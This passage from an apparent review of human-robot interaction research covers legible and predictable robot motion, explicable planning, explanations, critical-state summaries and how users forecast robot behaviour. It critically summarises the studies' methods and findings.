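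The model's probabilities correlated at 0.87 with the share of people who forecast correctly. People who had seen no visits did best with the shortest route, and those who had seen one did best with the 1-predictable robot. Those who had seen two did best with the 2-predictable robot, though its lead over the 1-predictable one was not significant. The researchers had selected layouts where they expected the largest gains from their planners, so the benefit in an ordinary room is probably smaller.

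The 2-predictable robot also annoyed people. Its formula ignores inefficiency in the first two moves, so it could start with a detour if that made the ending clear. One participant who had seen fewer than two moves wrote, "I want to beat this robot against a wall." Some people who had seen both moves still found its starting points strange or misleading. People who had seen at least one move mostly liked the 1-predictable robot. Fisac and colleagues suspect that a robot should balance several values of $t$, so that no part of the plan is too odd.

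The team then tested the 1-predictable robot in person with 14 people. A wheeled robot drove itself to five "power sources" projected on the floor. After it reached the third, security sensors became active, and the participant had to jam those at the third, fourth and fifth sources before the robot got there. Participants jammed each sensor by using a smartphone to drive a small toy robot into it. They could not control the wheeled robot, so they had to work out early where it would go.

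Participants completed significantly more missions when the wheeled robot was 1-predictable than when it took the shortest route ($p < 0.001$), and 12 of the 14 preferred working with the 1-predictable robot. Participants also jammed the sensors in the correct order more often when working with it ($p < 0.01$). A longer route may have given them a little extra time, but they could not have worked out the order from extra time alone. The order in which they drove to the sensors also showed what they predicted before they saw the outcome.

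This is better evidence than the correlation in the watering study that forecasts help a team. However, it comes from a small group playing a game in which forecasting the route was most of the task. The researchers did choose the four layouts fairly, including some where online participants had forecast the shortest route more accurately.

The same idea applies to a single movement. If a robot can reach its goal through a wide passage or a narrow one, the narrow one may be the 1-predictable choice because there are fewer sensible ways through it. A person standing in the narrow passage would probably prefer the robot to take the wide one.

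### Meeting a robot in a hallway

In a hallway, the robot's destination is usually obvious, but people still need to know which side it will pass on. Goyal and colleagues had 45 people walk up and down a hallway 2 metres wide, putting stickers on a pad at each end, while a robot came towards them. Each person met five versions of the robot:

- one that avoided collisions without trying to signal anything;
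- one that made its destination clear;
- one that signalled a passing side chosen at random;
- one that signalled the side the person seemed less likely to take;
- one that reinforced whichever side the two were already drifting towards.

The robot could only be heading for the far end of the corridor, so the version that made its destination clear drove straight there. Its motion was predictable and legible, at least about the destination. People still rated it the least competent of the five on average, and said that it ignored them or took the path they were already on.

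The researchers also measured how early the two were on course to pass comfortably, in seconds before the closest point of each encounter. This was only 0.08 seconds with the destination version and 0.28 seconds with the version that signalled nothing. It rose to 1.22 seconds when the passing side was chosen at random, and was highest, at 1.63 seconds, with the version that reinforced the emerging side.

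A clear signal therefore helped even when the robot took no account of the person's preference. But people rated the random-side robot no more competent than the one that signalled nothing, and some complained that it didn't adapt to them. The two versions that adapted got the highest ratings. They also did more of the work of avoiding a collision, so they may have succeeded as much by making room as by signalling clearly.

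Another 45 people walked the same hallway while listening to a recording and answering questions about it on a phone. They rated the robots much alike but still moved differently around them. Encounters with the version that reinforced the emerging side were on course 2.35 seconds ahead, compared with 0.81 seconds for the version that signalled nothing. People can evidently respond to a robot's movement without paying enough attention to form an opinion of it.

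### Crowded tables and robots that make mistakes

Most tests of legible reaching use two or three well-spaced objects. Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Clutter*, compared five objects in a row with 20 on a crowded table. A robot arm stopped partway through each reach, and 40 people ranked the objects they thought it was heading for. The study used two planners designed for legibility, an established one and one that treated the target as attracting the arm and every other object as repelling it.

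Clutter made people's guesses significantly worse with both planners. When an arm swings away from one object on a crowded table, it often swings towards another. The two planners performed about equally well with five objects, but the repulsion planner was clearly better with 20, so a test with only five objects could not have shown which one to use on a crowded table. The study did not include a predictable planner, so it cannot show whether legible motion keeps its advantage in clutter. Many participants asked for smoother movements, and many of those also wanted straight lines. The researchers note that consistency might be enough for a colleague who has trained with the robot, though not for a newcomer.

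Legibility may also matter less when the person's job is to catch errors. In the shape-placing study by Wang and colleagues, legible motion had no significant effect on how accurately supervisors judged whether the robot needed correcting, although it should have let them spot a wrong target sooner. One possible reason is that people waited until the robot had almost finished moving, when an early clue was of little use. With the robot that would have failed in 75% of trials, those who saw legible or predictable motion stepped in with only about 4% of its path left on average. Half of the planned failures also missed the holes altogether, so a swing towards a hole would not have revealed them. With only ten people in each of the six groups, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

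The robot's record made a larger difference. Supervisors failed to correct 11.3% of the less competent robot's mistakes, compared with 2.8% of the more competent robot's. They also made unnecessary corrections in 9.8% of the trials that the more competent robot would have got right, compared with 2.0% for the less competent one. The researchers had expected the opposite because they assumed people would trust a good robot and leave it alone. They suggest that people hold a capable robot to a higher standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt. If so, an odd but harmless movement is more likely to make people interrupt a reliable robot than an unreliable one.

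### Learned policies with a choice of style

The robots in these experiments mostly used planners, which calculate a path from an explicit formula. A designer can make such a robot more legible by changing the formula, but a policy learned from demonstrations has no such formula. Two recent systems add a way to adjust the style of a diffusion policy, which turns random noise into movements.

Shi and colleagues built a policy with a dial that runs from −1 for the most ambiguous movement to 1 for the most legible. To label their training examples, they needed a score for how clearly each position of the hand points to the goal. They assume that an observer is more likely to see the hand at a point $x$ the closer that point is to the goal, following a bell curve of width $\sigma$. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of the true goal, $P(g^*\mid x)$, and the penalty for that position is

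$$\phi(x) = -\log P(g^*\mid x)$$

For example, let $\sigma$ be 10 cm. When the hand is 20 cm from the right-hand block and 21 cm from the left-hand one, the right-hand block has a probability of 55% and the penalty is 0.60. If the hand swings out so that the distances are 20 and 25 cm, the probability rises to 75% and the penalty falls to 0.28. The score for a whole movement is the sum of these penalties, with the most weight on early positions.

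The researchers generated varied curved paths, ranked them by this score, and spread the ranks evenly along the dial. One network learned to draw a path of eight points for any setting, and another learned to turn the path into commands for the robot. In simulated reaching tasks with two blocks, the arm always reached its target, and its movements became steadily more legible as the dial was turned up. At the top setting, it matched an earlier diffusion method that produces only highly legible motion.

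The dial ranks paths by legibility, so its middle setting is not necessarily the most predictable, although Shi and colleagues describe it that way. A setting of 0 means that about half the training paths for that target were more legible and half were less. A path could rank in the middle because it ran straight to the block, or because it wandered out and back without favouring either block. A designer who wanted predictable motion would have to check the paths that the middle setting produced.

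In *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*, Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026) made the style of movement depend on the scene. They first trained an ordinary diffusion policy on 200 computer-generated demonstrations and froze it. They then trained two small add-on networks, one on the most legible fifth of the demonstrations and the other on the most efficient fifth. Each add-on adjusts the signals in the middle of the frozen network to shift the resulting movements towards one style. As with IODA, the original policy needs no retraining.

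The system uses a simple geometric test to choose between the add-ons. It draws an ellipse around the area between the robot and its goal. If another possible goal falls inside the ellipse, the system treats the scene as ambiguous and uses the legible style. Otherwise, it uses the efficient one.

The researchers compared the system with the unmodified policy and with their own reconstruction of the earlier highly legible method. Movements scored higher if they stayed farther from the wrong goal and took a shorter path. Distance from the wrong goal counted more when the goals were close together, and a short path counted more when they were far apart.

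| Task and scene | Unmodified policy | Always legible | Style chosen by scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching for a block, ambiguous | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Reaching for a block, clear | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.74 |
| Driving to a goal, ambiguous | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Driving to a goal, clear | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.76 |

Choosing the style by scene was slightly less clear in ambiguous scenes but avoided a great deal of unnecessary movement in clear ones. All the methods reached the goal more than 98% of the time. However, a method scores higher if it changes style as the goals move apart, which the new system is designed to do. The result therefore shows that the switch works as intended, but not that people would benefit from it.

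No people took part in the evaluation of either system. Jacquet Crétides and colleagues ran their policy on a real arm, where it took about 5 seconds to generate a movement, and they list a user study as future work. A study could test whether the switch surprises people. If someone nudges a spare block across the edge of the invisible ellipse, the arm may take a wide curve to a target that it approached directly a moment earlier.

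The ellipse is also based only on where objects are, although the tea study suggests that the right style of movement depends on what the person knows. On the fourth order, the cup next to the last one was already gone, and participants knew where the arm was going. If another cup had stood in the empty place, a geometric test might have selected an exaggerated reach, even if the participant already knew from the order slip which cup came next.

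## Should the robot fit the user's expectations, or should the user learn the robot?

Designers can close a gap between what a user expects and what a robot does by changing either one. Someone who has read the order slip can predict which cup the robot will reach for, even if the arm moves exactly as before. Similarly, designers can make Sally's arm keep moving when she tips the cup, as IODA does, or they can tell her beforehand that it swerves. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* treats these as two uses of the same knowledge, since a robot that estimates what the user expects can either conform to those expectations or try to change them. Conforming tends to reduce the robot's performance somewhat every time it acts. Changing expectations takes the user's time and attention, and they may forget what they learned.

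### Choosing the plan the user expects

Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, start from two models of the task. Each model lists the actions a robot can take, what they require, what they change and what they cost. One is the robot's own, and the other is the user's idea of it, which may be incomplete or wrong. If $\pi_H$ is the best plan according to the user's model, *explicable planning* looks for the plan $\pi$ that minimises

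$$c(\pi) + \lambda\,\delta(\pi, \pi_H)$$

Here $c(\pi)$ is the plan's cost to the robot and $\delta$ is the distance between the two plans. The weight $\lambda$, which is 1 in the original definition, sets how much a close match matters. The robot cannot simply carry out $\pi_H$, because the user's model may include actions the robot cannot perform.

One of their test robots delivers drinks and electronic devices on a tray. Suppose it has to take a phone and a cup of tea from the kitchen to a desk, and every action counts equally. The most efficient plan has five actions: load the phone, load the cup, drive to the desk, unload the phone, unload the cup. The user is worried about tea spilling on the phone and expects two trips, which take seven actions.

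Kulkarni and colleagues measure distance in three ways. *Action distance* is the share of all the different actions that appear in only one of the plans. There are six here, and only the drive back to the kitchen is missing from the single trip, so the distance is 1/6. *State distance* compares the situation after each step, and counts the extra steps of the longer plan as complete mismatches. If a situation consists of where the robot, the cup and the phone are, the distance is 0.74, because the plans diverge from the second step. (The third measure compares which actions make later ones possible.)

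| Plan | Cost | State distance | Total, $\lambda = 1$ | Total, $\lambda = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trip | 5 | 0.74 | 5.7 | 8.7 |
| Two trips | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 |

With state distance, the robot makes two trips once $\lambda$ exceeds about 2.7. With action distance, $\lambda$ would have to exceed 12, because the plans use nearly the same actions. The user worries about the cup and the phone being on the tray together, which action distance does not measure.

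The real system learns from people how to combine the distances. For a simulated self-driving car, 20 licensed drivers marked each action in the car's plans as expected or not, and a statistical model learned to predict the share of expected actions in a plan. The planner searched for plans with a high predicted share. It could not stop at the first good one, because a late action can lower the share, as when a car parks and then switches on its indicator.

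Ten people judged the plans for 13 new driving problems. They always rated a larger share of the actions as expected in the explicable plan than in the lowest-cost plan, but in seven problems the explicable plan had a higher cost. With the delivery robot, every explicable plan had a higher cost.

The robot must also know what the user expects, and users differ. Kulkarni and colleagues used a majority vote to build their car's model of what drivers expect. All 20 drivers wanted the car to signal before changing lanes, but they split 9 to 11 on whether it should signal as soon as it drifts from the centre of its lane, so the researchers left that rule out. The car will surprise about half of these drivers whether or not it signals while drifting.

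### Expectations that shift as the user watches

Explicable planning in this form assumes that the user's model stays the same while the robot acts. *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (Hanni and Zhang, 2021) drops that assumption. In its example, a robot retrieves valuables from a burning building and avoids long corridors near the fire because heat damages it. A supervisor who doesn't know this expects the shortest route. When the robot begins with a different item, the supervisor may guess that it is avoiding the fire, and a later detour around the flames then looks natural. By planning for this change in expectations, the robot can stay close to its own best route and surprise the supervisor mainly at the start.

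Their score for a plan with $T$ actions is

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{M} P(a_t\mid M)\,b_t(M)$$

where $b_t(M)$ is the probability that the user gives by step $t$ to a possible model $M$ of the robot, and $P(a_t\mid M)$ is how strongly someone with that model would expect the action $a_t$. The planner balances this score against the plan's cost.

Suppose a user is 80% sure that a robot taxi faces light rather than heavy traffic. They think it would fetch a nearby passenger 10% of the time in light traffic and 70% of the time in heavy traffic. At first they give a nearby pickup a 22% chance. This rises to 48% after they see one nearby pickup, and to 65% after they see two.

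Hanni and Zhang ran an experiment of this kind in which 60 people watched a taxi's schedule one passenger at a time, with 20 people seeing each schedule. They told participants that it was early morning, to suggest light traffic, although the traffic was heavy. Distant passengers paid double.

| Schedule | Passengers | Payoff | What people came to believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the taxi | Distant and nearby, alternating | 5.2 | Mixed views of the traffic |
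| Matches the starting belief | Four distant | −2.4 | Light traffic |
| Allows for changing beliefs | One distant, then three nearby | 4.2 | Heavy traffic |

The second schedule did what people expected but lost money, and it left them with a false belief. The third earned most of the possible payoff and corrected that belief. Participants reported what they believed about the traffic, not which passenger they expected next, so the experiment is better evidence that beliefs change than that predictions improve.

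### Telling the user what differs

A robot can also keep its own best plan and tell the user the facts that make it the best. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, study this with a robot inside a damaged building and a commander outside who has an old map. The commander expects the robot to take a certain corridor, and the robot reports that rubble is blocking it. The explanation is complete if the robot's plan $\pi$ is as cheap as any other in the commander's updated model $\hat M$:

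$$C_{\hat M}(\pi) = \min_{\pi'} C_{\hat M}(\pi')$$

The robot could report every difference between the maps, or only the smallest set that meets this condition. A short explanation is easier to absorb, but later information may make it seem wrong. Suppose the robot takes the east stairs and reports only that the corridor is blocked. The next day it justifies a different route by mentioning a new gap in a wall. Once the gap is on the commander's map, the earlier choice of the stairs may look like a mistake, because the commander doesn't know that the floor beyond the gap has collapsed.

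In the main study, 27 people judged the robot's plans on 12 maps. They earned points for correctly saying whether a plan was the best or merely workable, and were charged a small amount to see an explanation. Those who asked for one usually judged correctly. Plans that were best for the robot had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 facts to explain. Compromise plans had an average cost of 8.5 and needed one fact, and fully explicable plans had an average cost of 16 and needed none. These averages come from different mixes of maps, but they suggest that avoiding explanation altogether can greatly increase a plan's cost.

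Even when the plan was already the best one on their own map, people asked for an explanation about a third of the time. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this partly to the game, which punished mistakes, and partly to the mental effort of finding the best route. That effort is also a problem for explicable planning, which assumes that people expect the best plan in their model, when they may not have worked out what it is.

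Explanations of this kind suit a robot that plans from a map, because it can compare two maps and list the differences. The swerve of Sally's arm comes from a neural network, which contains no such list.

### Showing the moments that matter

Designers of a learned policy can instead show people what it does. Watching everything would take too long, so Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, propose selecting *critical states*, in which the choice of action matters a great deal. On an empty motorway, a car can steer slightly left or right without consequence. If the car in front brakes hard, it has to react correctly. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the long-run value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $|A|$ the number of possible actions. The state is critical if the best action beats the average action by more than a threshold $\tau$:

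$$\max_a Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a Q(s,a) > \tau$$

If three actions are worth 10, 9.9 and 9.8 on the empty road, the gap between the best and second-best is 0.1. If they are worth 10, −20 and −50 behind the braking car, the gap is 30. The researchers trained their policies with an entropy bonus, which makes a policy act randomly where its choice matters little and favour the best action where it matters a lot.

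In one study, 60 people saw two policies for steering a simulated car, one trained for 10,000 rounds and the other for 3,000. Their crash rates were similar, at one per 700 time steps and one per 640 respectively, but the policy with less training failed in a few simple traffic situations. One group saw ten critical states from each policy, another saw a one-minute drive, and a third saw randomly chosen states. Participants then looked at new situations and rated how likely they would be to take control.

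Only the group that had seen critical states was significantly more ready to take control from the worse policy ($p = 0.001$). Trust ratings showed a similar pattern, but it was not significant. Seeing ten well-chosen moments thus helped people distinguish two policies that would have looked nearly equal in a summary of crashes, although nobody had to take over a moving car.

In an earlier experiment, 72 people who judged policies for the video game Pong responded more readily to visible errors than to gaps in the examples they were shown. Their trust fell sharply when they saw the policy make a wrong move, but not significantly when the examples left out a critical state that a competent player would recognise, even though the omission implied that the policy might miss balls from one direction.

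Sally faces a further difficulty because the values $Q$ come from the reward for delivering drinks. The method might select the moment when a full cup is about to spill, but it cannot detect that the arm's pace over the second flower matters for watering.

### Teaching with wrong answers

Mathematics teachers sometimes show pupils an incorrect solution and ask them to correct it. In a thesis published online in August 2026, Narayan tested whether this method helps people learn a robot's policy. The study used the simulated taxi robot and a second robot that could pick up a skateboard so that its later moves took less effort. All participants watched the same demonstrations, practised on the same new layouts and saw the correct route after a mistake.

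Participants practised in one of three ways. Fourteen predicted the robot's route, thirteen predicted it and explained their reasoning, and twelve saw a wrong route, explained the error and corrected it. The wrong routes were based on common mistakes in an earlier study. All 39 participants then predicted routes on unseen layouts, and 30 returned for another test 24 to 36 hours later.

The form of practice made no significant difference to the number of correct routes, either immediately ($p = 0.53$) or later ($p = 0.87$), or to how much reward the predicted routes would have lost. Both groups that wrote explanations improved a little between the tests while the first group got slightly worse, and Narayan takes this as a sign of better retention. But the change did not differ significantly between groups ($p = 0.59$), and one group had only eight people left. It is therefore still unclear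 whether correcting wrong examples helps people remember a policy. Narayan estimates that a fair test would need 20 to 40 people per group.

The choice of robot had a clearer effect. People predicted the taxi's routes significantly better than the skateboarder's on the immediate test, probably because the skateboarder's costs were more finely balanced. Simplifying a robot's policy may improve users' predictions more than improving how they are taught.

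Of the 25 people who wrote explanations, 15 extrapolated mostly by reasoning about costs and rewards, such as whether a detour to a green square was worth it. Only two mostly copied earlier demonstrations, which is closer to IODA's assumption that a user expects whatever the robot did in the most similar case. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because people are more likely to think about costs and rewards when they see coloured squares on a grid than when they watch a moving arm. Those who reasoned about rewards also forecast better than most of the others, but the remaining groups were too small for a reliable comparison.

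A robot could try to detect misunderstandings while a lesson is going on. Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025), in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, did this with the roles reversed. They had 150 people teach a virtual robot the rules of a puzzle by showing it sets of three tokens. Each time, the person wrote down what they meant to teach, and a language model matched their words to a list of concepts. The mismatch score was

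$$S = 1 - \frac{\text{concepts both intended and learned}}{\text{concepts learned}}$$

or 1 if the robot learned nothing. People who received feedback based on this score achieved 81% of the maximum teaching result. Those who heard only whether the robot had learned something achieved 73%, and those without feedback 68%. The difference between the first two groups was only just significant on a one-sided test.

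When asked whether they had a correct mental model of how the robot learned, the first group gave an average rating of 2.06 out of 5, slightly below the other two groups. As with the forecasts of restaurant reviews, how well people felt they understood the system did not match how successfully they dealt with it.

The score also misses concepts that the teacher intended but the robot did not learn. If someone means to teach shapes and colours but the robot learns only colours, the formula gives $1 - 1/1 = 0$, a perfect match, although the paper lists this case as 0.5. Dividing by the number of concepts that were either intended or learned would give 0.5. This score compares what a teacher intended with what a robot learned, but to help Sally, a mismatch score would have to compare where she expects the cup to go with where it goes.

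### Forecasting success on an unfamiliar task

People will ask general-purpose robots to do things that nobody has seen the robots do, so neither a lesson nor long experience can prepare users for every request. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (February 2026) examines what information would help them. The researchers recruited 112 people online and excluded 11 who did not finish or repeatedly failed attention checks. The tasks, success rates, failures and videos all came from published robot evaluations.

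Each person judged 16 kitchen tasks, such as moving a bottle of tea to a refrigerator door. For each task they saw a different combination of four kinds of information, and for one task they saw none. After answering questions about the robot, they watched it succeed or fail, with the outcome drawn at random according to its real success rate.

| Information | Example for the bottle of tea | Found it useful |
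|---|---|---|
| Robot's estimate of its success rate | 20% | 79% |
| Robot's estimate of how it may fail | Picking up something else | 63% |
| Real success rate on a similar task | 80%, for a can of soup | 84% |
| Real failure on a similar task | Grasping the can, then stopping | 71% |

Every kind of information made people feel better equipped to assess the robot, and success rates did so more than failure descriptions. High success rates, unlike failure descriptions, also made people more comfortable having the robot do the task at home. This is not a reason to withhold failure descriptions, since people should not feel reassured when they learn that a robot may fail, for example by dropping a pan lid.

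Only the robot's own estimate significantly improved forecasts of success, which were then right 61.9% of the time. The researchers inferred these forecasts from how far people agreed that they felt confident of the robot's success. They counted agreement as a prediction of success and any other answer, including a neutral one, as a prediction of failure. The robots succeeded about 66% of the time on average, so always predicting success would have been at least as accurate. Predicting success whenever the stated rate was above one half would have been right about 76% of the time.

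The estimate was also unrealistically accurate. To avoid building an estimator, the researchers presented the real success rate as the robot's estimate. A robot that had to estimate its own chance of success would make errors, which would presumably make people's forecasts less accurate.

People rated real results from similar tasks as the most useful information, but these results did not significantly improve their forecasts. This may be because success rates within a pair of similar tasks differed by 30 percentage points on average, even though three members of the laboratory had matched each task with the one that needed the most similar skills. For example, a robot that put soup in the refrigerator four times out of five did the same with the tea only once. Most of these rates came from five trials, so some of the difference is chance. Nineteen participants remarked that the usefulness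 of such information depended on how similar the tasks were.

In their comments, 31 participants preferred real data and 30 preferred estimates. One participant called an estimate below 70% "iffy". Many asked for information that robot evaluations seldom report, such as how fast the robot works, how bad a failure could be and whether it can recover. Eight wanted to watch the robot try repeatedly.

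The researchers then set up a robot arm in a university lobby, where it repeatedly tried to put soup cans on a shelf, and questioned 14 people who watched. Most again found all four kinds of information useful, with no significant differences between them. Being near the robot seemed to make the consequences of failure more concrete; one person imagined a can landing on their ceramic floor.

The paper concludes that general-purpose robots should be "intentionally designed to behave predictably on new tasks". They could do this by performing about as well as they did on related tasks, or by giving users a way to visualise or forecast what they will do. The recommendation is sensible, and the mismatched pairs support its first half. But the study concerned whether a robot would succeed, not how it would move. An arm that succeeds at watering flowers nine times out of ten could still change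 pace when Sally did not expect it.

### Announcing the next action

A robot can forecast its own movements by saying what it is about to do. In *Joint Action Language Modelling for Transparent Policy Execution*, Wulff, Maharjan and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language-action model to do this for a robot arm that pushes blocks around a table. The model takes a camera image and a long-term goal as input and generates a short sentence about the next step, along with the numbers that specify the movement.

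In many of the comparisons, producing the sentence also improved the movement. With extra training on questions about robot scenes, the average squared difference from an expert's movement was 0.0020 when the model also produced a sentence and 0.0023 when it did not. The direction of the model's movements still matched the expert's poorly, with the better version scoring 0.16 on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation.

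A more basic difficulty is that the sentence and the movement can differ. The model learns both from examples, and nothing in the training makes the arm do what the sentence describes. Wulff and colleagues acknowledge this. They did not test the announcements on people. A false announcement could be worse than none, because someone who hears "moving to the left cup" may put a hand near the right one when they might otherwise have waited.

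Words also leave out detail. Sally would learn from "I will carry on along the flower bed" not to expect a stop, but she would not learn how fast the cup will travel, which she needs to know to choose a tilt. For a continuous task, showing the planned path, as Brooks and Szafir's headsets did, is probably more useful than a sentence.

### First use, repeated use and updates

The case for fitting the user's expectations is strong on a first attempt, because the user has had no chance to learn what the robot does in the new situation. A lesson can only cover uses that its designers thought of. An explanation may also come at a bad time. Kulkarni and colleagues point out that explanations add to a person's mental load, and Sally would find it hard to read one while pouring.

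The exception is when the expectation rests on a false belief that will matter later. The taxi that fetched only distant passengers did what people expected and left them thinking the roads were clear. If Sally's arm carried a heavy jug at its usual speed even though its grip was close to slipping, she might fill the jug higher next time. A small early surprise, such as a slower lift, would be better.

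The more often people use a robot, the stronger the case for having them learn its habits. Suppose that matching expectations adds 10 seconds to every delivery, while a lesson on the robot's faster habits takes five minutes. The lesson saves time overall after 30 deliveries, provided that the user remembers it. Users also learn from ordinary work without spending extra time, so lessons are most valuable for situations that are rare and where mistakes have serious consequences, since users are unlikely to meet these in everyday work. Lessons can cover such situations by showing users critical states. Lessons and experience both help little if the robot's habits are too complicated to learn.

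Updating the policy can make experience a handicap, because the people who knew the old version best will be the most confident in predictions that are now wrong. None of these studies tested people on a policy that had changed after they learned it. If every update requires a new five-minute lesson and updates arrive every 20 deliveries, the lessons in the example never save as much time as they take.

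IODA would not preserve the old behaviour either. It stores the states the user has seen, not the actions the old policy took in them, so after an update it would carry out whatever action the new policy chose in a familiar state. A user who watched the new version make a few ordinary deliveries might not notice the change. The taxi policies that Gross and colleagues trained behaved identically on five jobs and very differently on seven.

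Designers are better placed to find such changes than users are. Before releasing an update, they could run both versions from the same starting states, including some with the wrist tilted, and look for where the arm's behaviour differs most. They could train the new policy to keep any old behaviour that users depend on. If a change is worth having, they could show users only the moments where the arm now acts differently, much as model reconciliation covers only the facts that differ. For a single-task arm, this might take a minute of the user's time. A general-purpose model could change in more ways than anyone could show, and its record of success on earlier tasks would come from the previous version.
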